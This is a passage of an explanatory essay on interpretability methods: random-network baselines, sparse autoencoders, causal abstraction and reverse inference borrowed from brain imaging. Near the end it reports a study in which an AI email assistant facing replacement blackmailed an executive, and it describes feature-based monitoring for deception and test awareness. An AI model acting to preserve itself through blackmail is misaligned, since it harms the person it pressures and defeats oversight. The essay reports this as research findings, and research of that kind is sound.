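The closest equivalent of the dead salmon for a language model is the scrambled copy described in the first section, which has random weights. Interpretability researchers were comparing trained networks with random ones well before any of them mentioned the salmon. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They found that some maps still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could read a good deal of information from random networks.

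*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper later revised, begins with a deliberately careless example. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations within each sentence. For each layer, they found the main directions along which the averages varied and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations passed p < 0.05, as about one in twenty would by chance. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

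The two results look alike but have different causes, which fall under two of the paper's four categories of failure. The scattered correlations are estimation error from limited data or too many tests, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe's success may well be genuine, since a random network passes on traces of the words it receives and reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The mistake would be to report it as evidence that the network computes sentiment, which the paper calls a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what she claims.

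Another failure is misspecification, in which even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly. For example, if a researcher considers only explanations based on carrying for the network mentioned earlier, which does modular addition with a Fourier transform, even the best one will be poor. She can detect this by reporting how much of the network's behaviour her explanation gets wrong. Finally, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and the paper describes it as the field's deepest problem.

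### Well-labelled features in random networks

The best-known result of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They used the trained models, copies with random weights, and a control that replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it appeared.

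They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to predict which words in a text would activate it. Researchers often use the score on these predictions to measure how interpretable an autoencoder's features are. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

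A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, which the usual scores don't measure. In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

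### An algorithm for any network

Autoencoders look for structure without a theory, whereas in causal abstraction a researcher starts with a possible algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. She looks for a part of the activations that corresponds to each variable in the algorithm, then tests the match by swapping values between two inputs, much as Gupta and colleagues did to plant circuits in their benchmark. An algorithm that correctly predicts the network's output after every swap scores 100%.

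To find the matching parts, she needs a map from activations to variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which treat each variable as a set of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. This helps explain the result, because a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations and then compute the algorithm's variables itself.

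Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. Using language models with random weights, they reached 100% on the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the apple. They also found matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training went on, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The map's complexity therefore adds information to the score, and researchers should report both.

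Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches, but networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a researcher limited to linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### Why correction cannot choose between explanations

A network can have several good explanations even when the researcher considers only simple ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

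Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The search that started from algorithms instead tested only two candidates, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place. XOR can be computed, for example, as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate steps, so saying that a unit computes a step of one method is a different claim about the network from saying that it computes a step of the other.

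*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an even smaller case. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X,  B = X,  output = A or B

The output always equals X. Three circuits reproduce it perfectly: A alone with B set to zero, B alone with A set to zero, and the full circuit with both units. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

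The salmon's active voxels came from noise, and a stricter cutoff or a second scan would have removed them. This network has no noise, and both small circuits give the correct output for every possible input, so no cutoff or additional data can distinguish between them. Comparing the network with random copies may not help either, because both circuits could do better on the network than on any copy.

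Setting A and B separately does distinguish the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the full circuit. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the explanations. Until someone finds them, an honest researcher would report every explanation that fits, even though a single circuit would be more satisfying to publish.

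### Testing against random copies

When the question is whether training produced a structure at all, random copies allow a simple significance test. The researcher runs her whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If training made no difference, the trained network would be as likely as any of the 20 copies to come first, so its chance would be 1 in 21. Twenty copies are therefore enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the trained network beats all of them. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

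Testing many layers raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would require p < 0.0016, which takes at least 639 copies. Researchers can instead include the search in the test, as they do with shuffled labels, by comparing only the best layer of each network, for which 20 copies are enough.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies for each. The first probed BERT for the sentiment of film reviews. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

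The third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly, and by the end the difference from the random copies was large compared with the variation among them. So the model does build up a representation of geography, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

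### Choosing what to randomise

The result depends heavily on the comparison, as these examples show:

| Comparison | What it keeps | What the trained network shows by doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | The activations contain the information |
| Noise in place of words | The trained layers | The score depends on words having stable representations |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training added something |
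| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the model stores about single tokens | The layers added something |
| One layer random | Everything learned elsewhere | That layer contributes |
| A partly trained version | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |

Chance-level guessing is the weakest baseline and the most common. If Heap and colleagues had compared the trained models only with noise, the autoencoders' features would have looked like a clear success. The way the weights are randomized also matters. Heap and colleagues tested both the model's weights from the start of training and new random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones. The model with the matched weights behaved more like the trained model, perhaps because the overall size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

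A comparison can also be too strict. A version of the model saved shortly before the end of training will have nearly all the structure of the final one, so finding no difference between them would be little evidence about whether the structure exists. Other comparisons test the wrong claim. Rotating a layer's activations at random scrambles the individual units but preserves all the information a linear probe could use. This makes it a good test of the claim that single units represent concepts, but nearly useless for testing whether directions do.

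The comparison should keep whatever researchers already know about and remove only what the claim is about, a principle Rubinov applied to brain networks. A test of whether a direction represents honesty should at least keep the embeddings, because a model can store the word "honest" without a concept of honesty.

### What random networks really contain

Some researchers would object to comparing these results to the dead salmon. No information about the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so any pattern related to them had to be noise. A random network does receive the text, and different sentences produce different activations, so a probe that reads parts of speech from those activations is detecting real information about the text.

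Heap and colleagues explain how the same could be true of sparse autoencoders. Language is sparse, in that any one concept appears in few sentences. Suppose the activations x that represent a text are a mixture of sparse features z, so that x = D·z plus some noise. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z + W·noise

The features z are still there, but in new directions. An autoencoder that recovers them correctly describes structure in the text, which the random layer only preserved. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or increasing sparsity matters more in language models.

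Random layers can also be useful. In 2024, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas found that transformers could learn surprisingly capable algorithms when only their embeddings were trained and everything else stayed random. An algorithm found in such a network would very likely be real.

Brain researchers faced a version of this objection too. Critics of Eklund and colleagues argued that resting brains are not a true null, and that the imaginary tasks were unrealistic or had the same timing for everyone, so people might really share some response. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) repeated the analyses with two imaginary tasks and different timings for each person, and the false-positive rates did not fall. But the critics were partly right about one set of scans, from Oulu in Finland, where even the permutation test found too many active regions when it looked for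 activity across a single group. The cause appeared to be signals from the body, such as breathing and heartbeat, that were similar across people. After the researchers removed these signals with a method trained on the Oulu scans, the false-positive rate fell to about 5%.

A positive result on a random network therefore needs an explanation before anyone dismisses it. If the same structure is in the text or the embeddings, the analysis may be working correctly, and the only error is crediting the trained network with creating that structure. If a flexible map or probe has computed the answer itself, the error is in the method.

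How much structure a random network passes on from its input also depends on the kind of input. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a word like "serendipitous" is. Concepts such as deception may be closer to the chess example, since they depend on how the parts of a situation relate to each other. If so, a probe for deception would more easily do better on a trained network than on a random one. But it could still do so by detecting something simpler that training also produced, such as whether a character in the text is being rude.

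## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

The checks described so far help a researcher decide whether a finding is real. Suppose it is, and a certain brain region reliably becomes more active when people receive a reward. In a new experiment, the same region becomes active while people punish someone who cheated them. If a researcher concludes from this activity that they find punishment rewarding, that is a reverse inference: it infers a mental process from an active brain region. Researchers often draw reverse inferences and rarely estimate how strong they are.

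### An argument in three steps

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, broke the reasoning into three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during a task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people engaged in mental process X.
3. Therefore, people engaged in process X during this task.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Rain makes the pavement wet, but a wet pavement doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed a car. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only during process X, but neuroscientists know of few areas like that.

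Poldrack's punishment example comes from a 2004 study in which people played an economic game in a scanner and could punish partners who had betrayed them. When the punishment was effective, activity rose in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another group compared rats nursing their pups with rats receiving cocaine. The striatum was more active during nursing, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Both conclusions may be true, but the striatum also helps to control movement and form habits, so its activity alone doesn't establish either.

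Reverse inference was central to these two studies. More often, researchers use it in passing to explain activity they did not expect. Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper did this, including Poldrack's own, but did not want the practice to stop, because an invalid argument can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Reviewers later began to write about "the reverse inference fallacy". In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) called this unfortunate and denied ever having described reverse inference as wholly fallacious.

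### Weighing the evidence

If reverse inference isn't proof, it may still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) · P(X) / [P(Z | X) · P(X) + P(Z | not X) · P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that people are engaging in process X before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability once we know that area Z is active. The same rule is easier to use with odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

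posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. It is large only if the area is selective, meaning it is active much more often when people engage in the process than when they don't.

Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers have long associated with language. The data came from BrainMap, a database that in 2005 held results of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the region and counted the comparisons with reported activity inside the cube.

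| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

P(Z | X) is 166/869, or about 0.191, and P(Z | not X) is 199/2,353, or about 0.085. The Bayes factor is their ratio, about 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

If we assign a prior probability of 0.5 to a task involving language, activity in the cube raises that probability to 0.69. But researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that the task was not designed to engage, which should have a lower prior. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior is only about 0.20.

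The association is clearly real. The gap between 19.1% and 8.5% would be more than eight standard errors wide if the comparisons were independent. But only 166 of the 365 comparisons in BrainMap that showed activity in the cube involved language, so anyone who guessed "language" each time would have been wrong more often than right.

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The posteriors below follow from the Bayes factors.

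| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

A larger cube includes neighbouring tissue with other functions. Broca's area, as researchers often outline it, has roughly the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so "Broca's area was active" is weaker evidence of language than the 20-millimetre result suggests. Activity in the smallest cube is stronger evidence, though that estimate probably rests on far fewer reports of activity. Even this evidence is not strong enough to make a process likely if it seemed unlikely beforehand.

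### What the numbers leave out

BrainMap's labels are broad. Its "language" category covers spelling, speech sounds, meaning, speech and grammar, and its "reasoning" category has no subdivisions. Researchers usually want to infer something more specific, such as that people were retrieving the meanings of words. The BrainMap figure of 2.3 doesn't apply to such an inference, which would require a database coded with a better classification of mental processes.

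A database also contains only what researchers chose to study and report, and they are more likely to report activity in an area where they expected it. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0*, point out that a study with 15 to 20 participants and a strict statistical threshold will detect only a fraction of the real effects. An area can then seem to respond to only one task because its responses to others fell just short of significance. Pooling many studies reduces this problem. Pooled results showed, for instance, that the amygdala, which many people had treated as the brain's fear centre, is at least as active during disgust as during fear.

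The prior is the hardest part, because it depends on the task. Language is very likely if people are reading and much less likely if they are watching coloured dots, so no single prior applies whenever Broca's area is active. Poldrack saw this as an opportunity, because researchers can choose a task that makes the process likely, or collect evidence from behaviour. Joshua Greene and colleagues, for example, scanned people considering moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. From the active regions, they inferred that personal dilemmas like this engage emotion more than impersonal ones do. They also found that people took longer to call such an act appropriate than inappropriate, whereas for impersonal dilemmas it was the other way round. This delay is what one would expect if people approve of the act only after overcoming an emotional reaction,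 so emotion was a plausible explanation even without the scans.

### Love, disgust and the insula

In November 2007, the *New York Times* published an article that used reverse inference to interpret how voters' brains responded to pictures of presidential candidates. Poldrack quotes several of its conclusions in the talk *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The article took activity in the insula as evidence that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, and activity in the amygdala as a sign of anxiety. Seventeen neuroscientists, including Poldrack, replied that a brain region is typically involved in many mental states, and that positive emotions also activate the amygdala.

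Four years later the newspaper published an article by Martin Lindstrom, a marketing consultant, who had scanned eight men and eight women while they watched and listened to a ringing iPhone. Lindstrom reported a "flurry of activation" in the insula, described the region as associated with love and compassion, and concluded that the participants loved their iPhones. In a reply signed by 44 other neuroscientists, Poldrack pointed out that the insula is active in as many as one-third of imaging studies, and that in decision-making studies it is more often associated with negative emotions than positive ones.

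The same region had been taken as a sign of disgust at a politician in 2007 and of love for a telephone in 2011. The one-third figure shows how weak the evidence for either conclusion was. If the insula is also active in a third of studies unrelated to love, the Bayes factor is at most 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3, which assumes that love activates the insula every time. Someone who gave the iPhone theory a 10% chance beforehand should then give it at most 25%.

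### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Neuroscientists have had the same argument among themselves, with far more data. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, just above the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, attention, working memory, detecting conflicts between responses, and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) tried to find out which of these best describes what the region does.

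They had a stake in the answer. In their study of people excluded from a game, mentioned earlier for its correlation of 0.88, they had taken activity in this area as a sign that social rejection and physical pain share a mechanism. That inference would be much stronger if the area responded mainly to pain.

Their evidence came from Neurosynth, a program that automates what Poldrack did with BrainMap. It extracts the coordinates of active spots from the tables of published papers, finds the words each paper uses often, and calculates how strongly each word is associated with activity at each voxel. In June 2015 it covered 10,903 studies. Lieberman and Eisenberger chose eight evenly spaced points in the area and compared the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" (how much something stands out). "Pain" was significantly associated with activity at seven of the points, "conflict"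 at one, and the other two terms at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest score at six of the eight points.

Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed with nearly every step. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he first objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by Z-score, which measures how sure we can be that an association exists. It rises with the strength of the association but also with the amount of data, and researchers have studied pain a great deal. An association can be weak even when we are very sure it exists. In the BrainMap counts, one that was more than eight standard errors from zero gave a Bayes factor of only 2.3. Lieberman and Eisenberger also had posterior probabilities, but ran their tests on the Z-scores because they thought small samples were less likely to inflate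 them. Yarkoni replied that if a term has too little data for a fair comparison, researchers should wait for more.

#### The choice of prior

At one of the points Yarkoni checked, the Neurosynth website gave a posterior probability of 82% for pain. Neurosynth calculates this using a prior of 50% for every term, so that common terms don't swamp rare ones, but the word "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of its studies. The 82% is therefore not the share of studies with activity there that were about pain. The Bayes factor is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6, so with a prior of 3.5% the posterior probability would be about 14%.

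Yarkoni (2015) mapped these probabilities over the whole brain in a second post, *Still not selective*. With the 50% prior, they ran from about 70% to 90%. With the 3.5% prior, they never rose much above 20%, and in most of the dorsal anterior cingulate they stayed below 10%. The probabilities there for "reward" and "working memory" were about as high as for "pain", and those for "motor", which occurs in about 18% of studies, were much higher.

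But this ranking isn't a fair test of what the area does either. "Motor" ranks higher largely because researchers publish so many studies of movement. Yarkoni accepts that the 3.5% prior is probably no more realistic than the 50% one, since nobody knows how often people feel pain compared with how often they are scanned feeling it. The Bayes factor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the prior. A factor of 4.6 is moderate evidence for pain, and is higher than the factor for language in Broca's area with a cube of ordinary size. But it is much weaker evidence than most readers would take "selective" to mean.

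#### The choice of rivals

Lieberman and Eisenberger's main analysis compared pain with three alternatives, although Neurosynth contained more than 3,000 terms. They chose functions that other researchers had proposed for the area, but left out several, including fear, learning the value of things, and control of the heartbeat and other automatic responses. When Yarkoni ranked all the terms by posterior probability, "pain" often no longer came first. At the point where "pain" reached 82%, "experiencing" had 86% and "empathic" 81%. At another point, "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" ranked highest, with "pain" some way below them.

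Yarkoni also compared pain with other topics, using only studies that mentioned one topic and not the other. Pain activated the area more often than emotion or touch did, but not significantly more often than fear, salience or automatic bodily responses. Each test used a few hundred studies and could easily miss a real difference, so the results are weak evidence that pain and fear activate the area equally often. But the burden of proof was on the people claiming that pain was special.

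Even a large and significant difference could arise just because the pain studies produced stronger feelings than the emotion studies. Researchers can easily cause real pain in a scanner, but most studies of emotion use pictures that upset people only a little. The area would therefore be active more often in the pain studies even if it played exactly the same part in pain and in emotion. Databases of published results cannot correct for this, because they record the words researchers used but not how strongly participants felt anything.

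#### A count by hand

Ten neuroscientists, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, then wrote a letter to the journal, *Pain in the ACC?* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2016), in which they replaced the automatic word count with human judgement. They took one of the seven supposedly pain-selective points, found 647 studies reporting activity within 8 millimetres of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. Of these, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition and 20% were about social or emotional processes. They added that recordings from single cells have found neurons in the area that respond during foraging, attention, movement and the expectation of reward, and that only a small minority respond to pain. The area has some 550 million neurons, so a single word is unlikely to describe what it does.

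Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to Yarkoni that "selective" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, only pain activates the area. In the weak sense, which they said they had meant, pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. The weak claim is easier to defend, but it depends on which terms the researcher is interested in. It also doesn't support the inference they needed for social rejection, because an area can respond most reliably to pain and still be active mostly for other reasons.

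Both sides agreed throughout that parts of the area are active more often in studies of pain than in many other studies. Neurosynth's creators had published this finding in 2011.

### Asking a narrower question

Most defenders of reverse inference accept Poldrack's arithmetic and try to improve the numbers that go into it. Florian Hutzler proposed calculating them within a single task. As an invented example, suppose a region is active in half of all imaging studies, which makes it nearly useless as a sign of any particular process. In one reading task, it might still be active 80% of the time when people sound words out and 10% of the time when they recognise them at a glance. For a new study using the same task, activity in the region would then favour sounding out with a Bayes factor of 8, regardless of how often the region is active in other tasks.

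Poldrack accepted this analysis and had made a similar point with Anthony Wagner in 2004. But researchers rarely have the earlier data from the same task that Hutzler's method needs, because they mostly use reverse inference when a task is new and they don't know what to expect.

Edouard Machery proposed comparing two specific hypotheses and leaving out the prior altogether. If two theories say that a task involves process X₁ or process X₂, the researcher calculates

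P(Z | X₁) / P(Z | X₂)

and prefers X₁ if the ratio is high. The area may respond to a hundred other things, as long as it responds much more to X₁ than to X₂. This suits psychologists who are choosing between two worked-out theories of the same task. But the ratio doesn't give the probability that either theory is right, and if people are doing something that neither theory mentions, it will favour whichever is less wrong.

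Philosophers call this choosing the best of a bad lot. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, see the same problem in the comparison of pain with three other terms. They distinguish strong reverse inference, in which a researcher accepts the best available explanation, from weak reverse inference, in which she uses it only to decide what to test next. For example, if an area linked to mental imagery is unexpectedly active, she might run a second experiment that makes imagery easier or harder. A Bayes factor of 2 may be enough for that purpose, because the second experiment will show whether the guess was wrong. Much ordinary laboratory work uses weak reverse inference, which Poldrack was not criticizing.

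### Decoding the state of a new person

A brain region that takes part in many mental processes may still contribute to a pattern of activity that is typical of only one. In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish inferences based on the location of activity from those based on patterns of activity. Elsewhere, they argue that a successful reverse inference doesn't require each mental process to have its own place in the brain.

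To find such patterns, researchers train a decoder, the counterpart of a probe in a neural network. Weiskopf (2020), in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, describes a common version. Each voxel's activity xᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, and the decoder adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A score above zero means one state and a score below zero means the other. Training adjusts the weights until the scores separate the labelled examples as widely as possible. Researchers then test the weights on other scans, ideally from different people.

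In an early success in 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained a decoder on visual cortex activity from people looking at stripes that tilted one way or the other. They then overlaid the two sets of stripes and asked people to attend to one. The picture was the same whichever set they attended to, but the decoder could still identify that set from their brain activity.

The best-known decoder for a feeling is the pain signature that Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013, two years before the cingulate dispute. They trained it on people who felt heat on the arm, some of it painful, and it drew on many brain regions, including the anterior cingulate. Their four studies included 114 people. In a new group of participants, the signature correctly identified 93% of the cases of painful heat (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 93% of the cases of harmless warmth (its specificity).

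These numbers are what a reverse inference needs, because

Bayes factor = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For painful heat against warmth, this gives 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13, which counts as strong evidence. With a prior of 0.1, a positive result raises the probability of pain to about 0.6. With the same prior, activity in Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube would have raised the probability of language only to 0.2.

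Wager and colleagues also tested the signature on people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up and were looking at pictures of their former partner. In distinguishing physical pain from this social pain, the signature had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 73%, for a Bayes factor of about 3. Its accuracy rose to 95% when it only had to pick the more painful of two conditions in the same person. That comparison removes differences between people but assumes that one of the two conditions is painful. In the last study, an opioid painkiller weakened the signature's response, as expected if the signature tracks pain and not just heat.

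### What decoding fixes and what it leaves open

Decoding lets researchers measure selectivity instead of estimating it from the words in abstracts. They can put people in another mental state and count the false alarms, where the pattern occurs without the process. Testing on new people also protects against the circular analysis described earlier. Kragel and colleagues (2018) contrast this approach with brain mapping, which describes where information is, whereas a decoding model specifies how the parts of a system jointly predict a state or a behaviour.

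Inferring a mental process from a decoder's output still requires a prior. If only one in a hundred people tested is in pain, a positive result with a Bayes factor of 13 raises the probability of pain to only about 12%.

The pain signature's specificity is also known only for the states that researchers have tested. Its Bayes factor is 13 against warmth and 3 against heartbreak, but these figures can't be used to work out its Bayes factor against nausea or an itch. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves note that a decoder that separates pain from no pain can't show whether an area is better described by pain or by working memory, and that one trained on both wouldn't test for conflict or salience. Their solution was to consider every term in a large database at once, but such a database has the faults already described, so researchers can choose either careful comparisons with a few alternatives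 or rough comparisons with many.

A decoder that does well on new people from the same study may still not work well elsewhere. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) notes that most decoders have been accurate on a narrow set of mental states, with little evidence that they work at other laboratories, with other experimental designs or in other populations. It proposes building decoders from the whole published literature, but this brings back the problem of relying on the words used in papers.

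Finally, a decoder may predict a mental state without finding the activity that produces it. Accuracy tests the whole pattern of activity, and *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (2014) points out that it doesn't show which voxels contributed significantly. Weiskopf therefore rejects the view that decoding by itself solves reverse inference. Suppose region N₁ carries out a process and always triggers activity in region N₂, which has no part in the process. A decoder can predict the process equally well from either region. Indicators like N₂ are good enough for doctors, who can diagnose diabetes from a blood test that doesn't measure its cause.

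Weiskopf calls an inference predictive if it requires only a reliable indicator, and functional if it also claims that the activity occurs because it carries out the process. For some purposes, prediction is enough. A court could use a brain pattern that reliably accompanied lying, even if the pattern came from the effort of keeping a story straight and not from forming an intention to deceive. But the pattern would then miss anyone who could lie without effort.

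## Inferring a model's state from its labelled features

Suppose an auditor finds a feature in a language model that is most active on passages about con artists and forged letters, and labels it "deception". Later the feature becomes active while the model answers a customer's question about a refund, and she reports that the model was deceiving the customer. This is the reverse inference that Poldrack analysed, with a feature in place of a brain region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names reverse inference as a central problem of brain imaging and argues that interpretability needs to confront similar problems.

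The auditor's argument has an extra weakness because she took her label from texts that other people had written about deception, and the model was only reading them. Researchers linked the striatum to reward by scanning people while they received rewards, so those people were in the state in question. Even if the auditor's feature were perfectly selective, she could infer only that a text has to do with deception. To conclude that the model is deceiving someone, she also needs evidence about what the model is doing.

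### What a label rests on

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and often also at the words it makes the model more likely to write. In a new transcript, the feature may be only moderately active, and moderate activity can occur on text quite different from the examples used to label it.

A "deception" feature could activate on many texts when the model isn't deceiving anyone. A character in a novel might lie, or a user might quote a newspaper report about fraud. The model might be explaining how phishing works, refusing to write a fake review, or telling a user that it doesn't want to mislead them. Even if the model does represent someone as deceptive, that person could be the user.

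Sofroniew and colleagues tested whose emotions their emotion vectors represent, using dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other speaker. The directions were nearly the same whether the speaker was the user, the AI assistant or "Person 1". An active "afraid" vector therefore doesn't show whose fear it represents. When they ran some of the vectors over transcripts from the model's training, most of the strong activations came from role-play the task called for or from emotional material the model was reading.

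Anthropic faced the same problem in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Researchers asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and looked for emotions that it represented but did not express. In one answer, features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" became active where the model was writing that it did not want to perform emotions it didn't feel. The labels could be read as signs of hidden distress, but Anthropic concluded that the features did not obviously show anything beyond the literal text.

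### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it never to name the emotion. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across emotions. They then measured how strongly new activations pointed along each vector, and inferred that the vectors encode broad concepts of emotions rather than particular words.

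*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examined how much of this evidence word associations could explain. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order. The original stories were not public, so the test used 709 stories that a different model had written about 12 emotions, following the same instructions. On topics held back for testing, Barenholtz could identify the right emotion from the averages 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

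The ban on naming emotions addresses Keeman's objection that earlier studies relied on explicit emotion words, but it still allows words associated with those emotions. In one of the original stories, for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it uses many words that often appear near that word in other texts.

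Barenholtz does not conclude that Claude lacks emotion concepts, and points to two kinds of evidence that word averages cannot explain. One comes from a test in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

The other evidence comes from steering. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero. The vectors can therefore change what the model does, but it is still unclear how much the "desperate" vector contributed to the blackmail in runs where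 nobody had added it.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets these results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that their results do not imply subjective experience.

They also reported a failed probe for a lasting emotional state. They trained it on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. In held-out dialogues with a hidden emotion, it chose the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out result alone could have led them to conclude that the probe detected hidden emotions.

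### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used features to search for misconduct while it was training Mythos Preview. Researchers used matched pairs of texts to find features for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% for a comparison set. At this threshold, each feature would flag about one transcript in a hundred even if the model never misbehaved, as long as the transcripts resembled the comparison set. Another Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and read the most worrying of the rest themselves.

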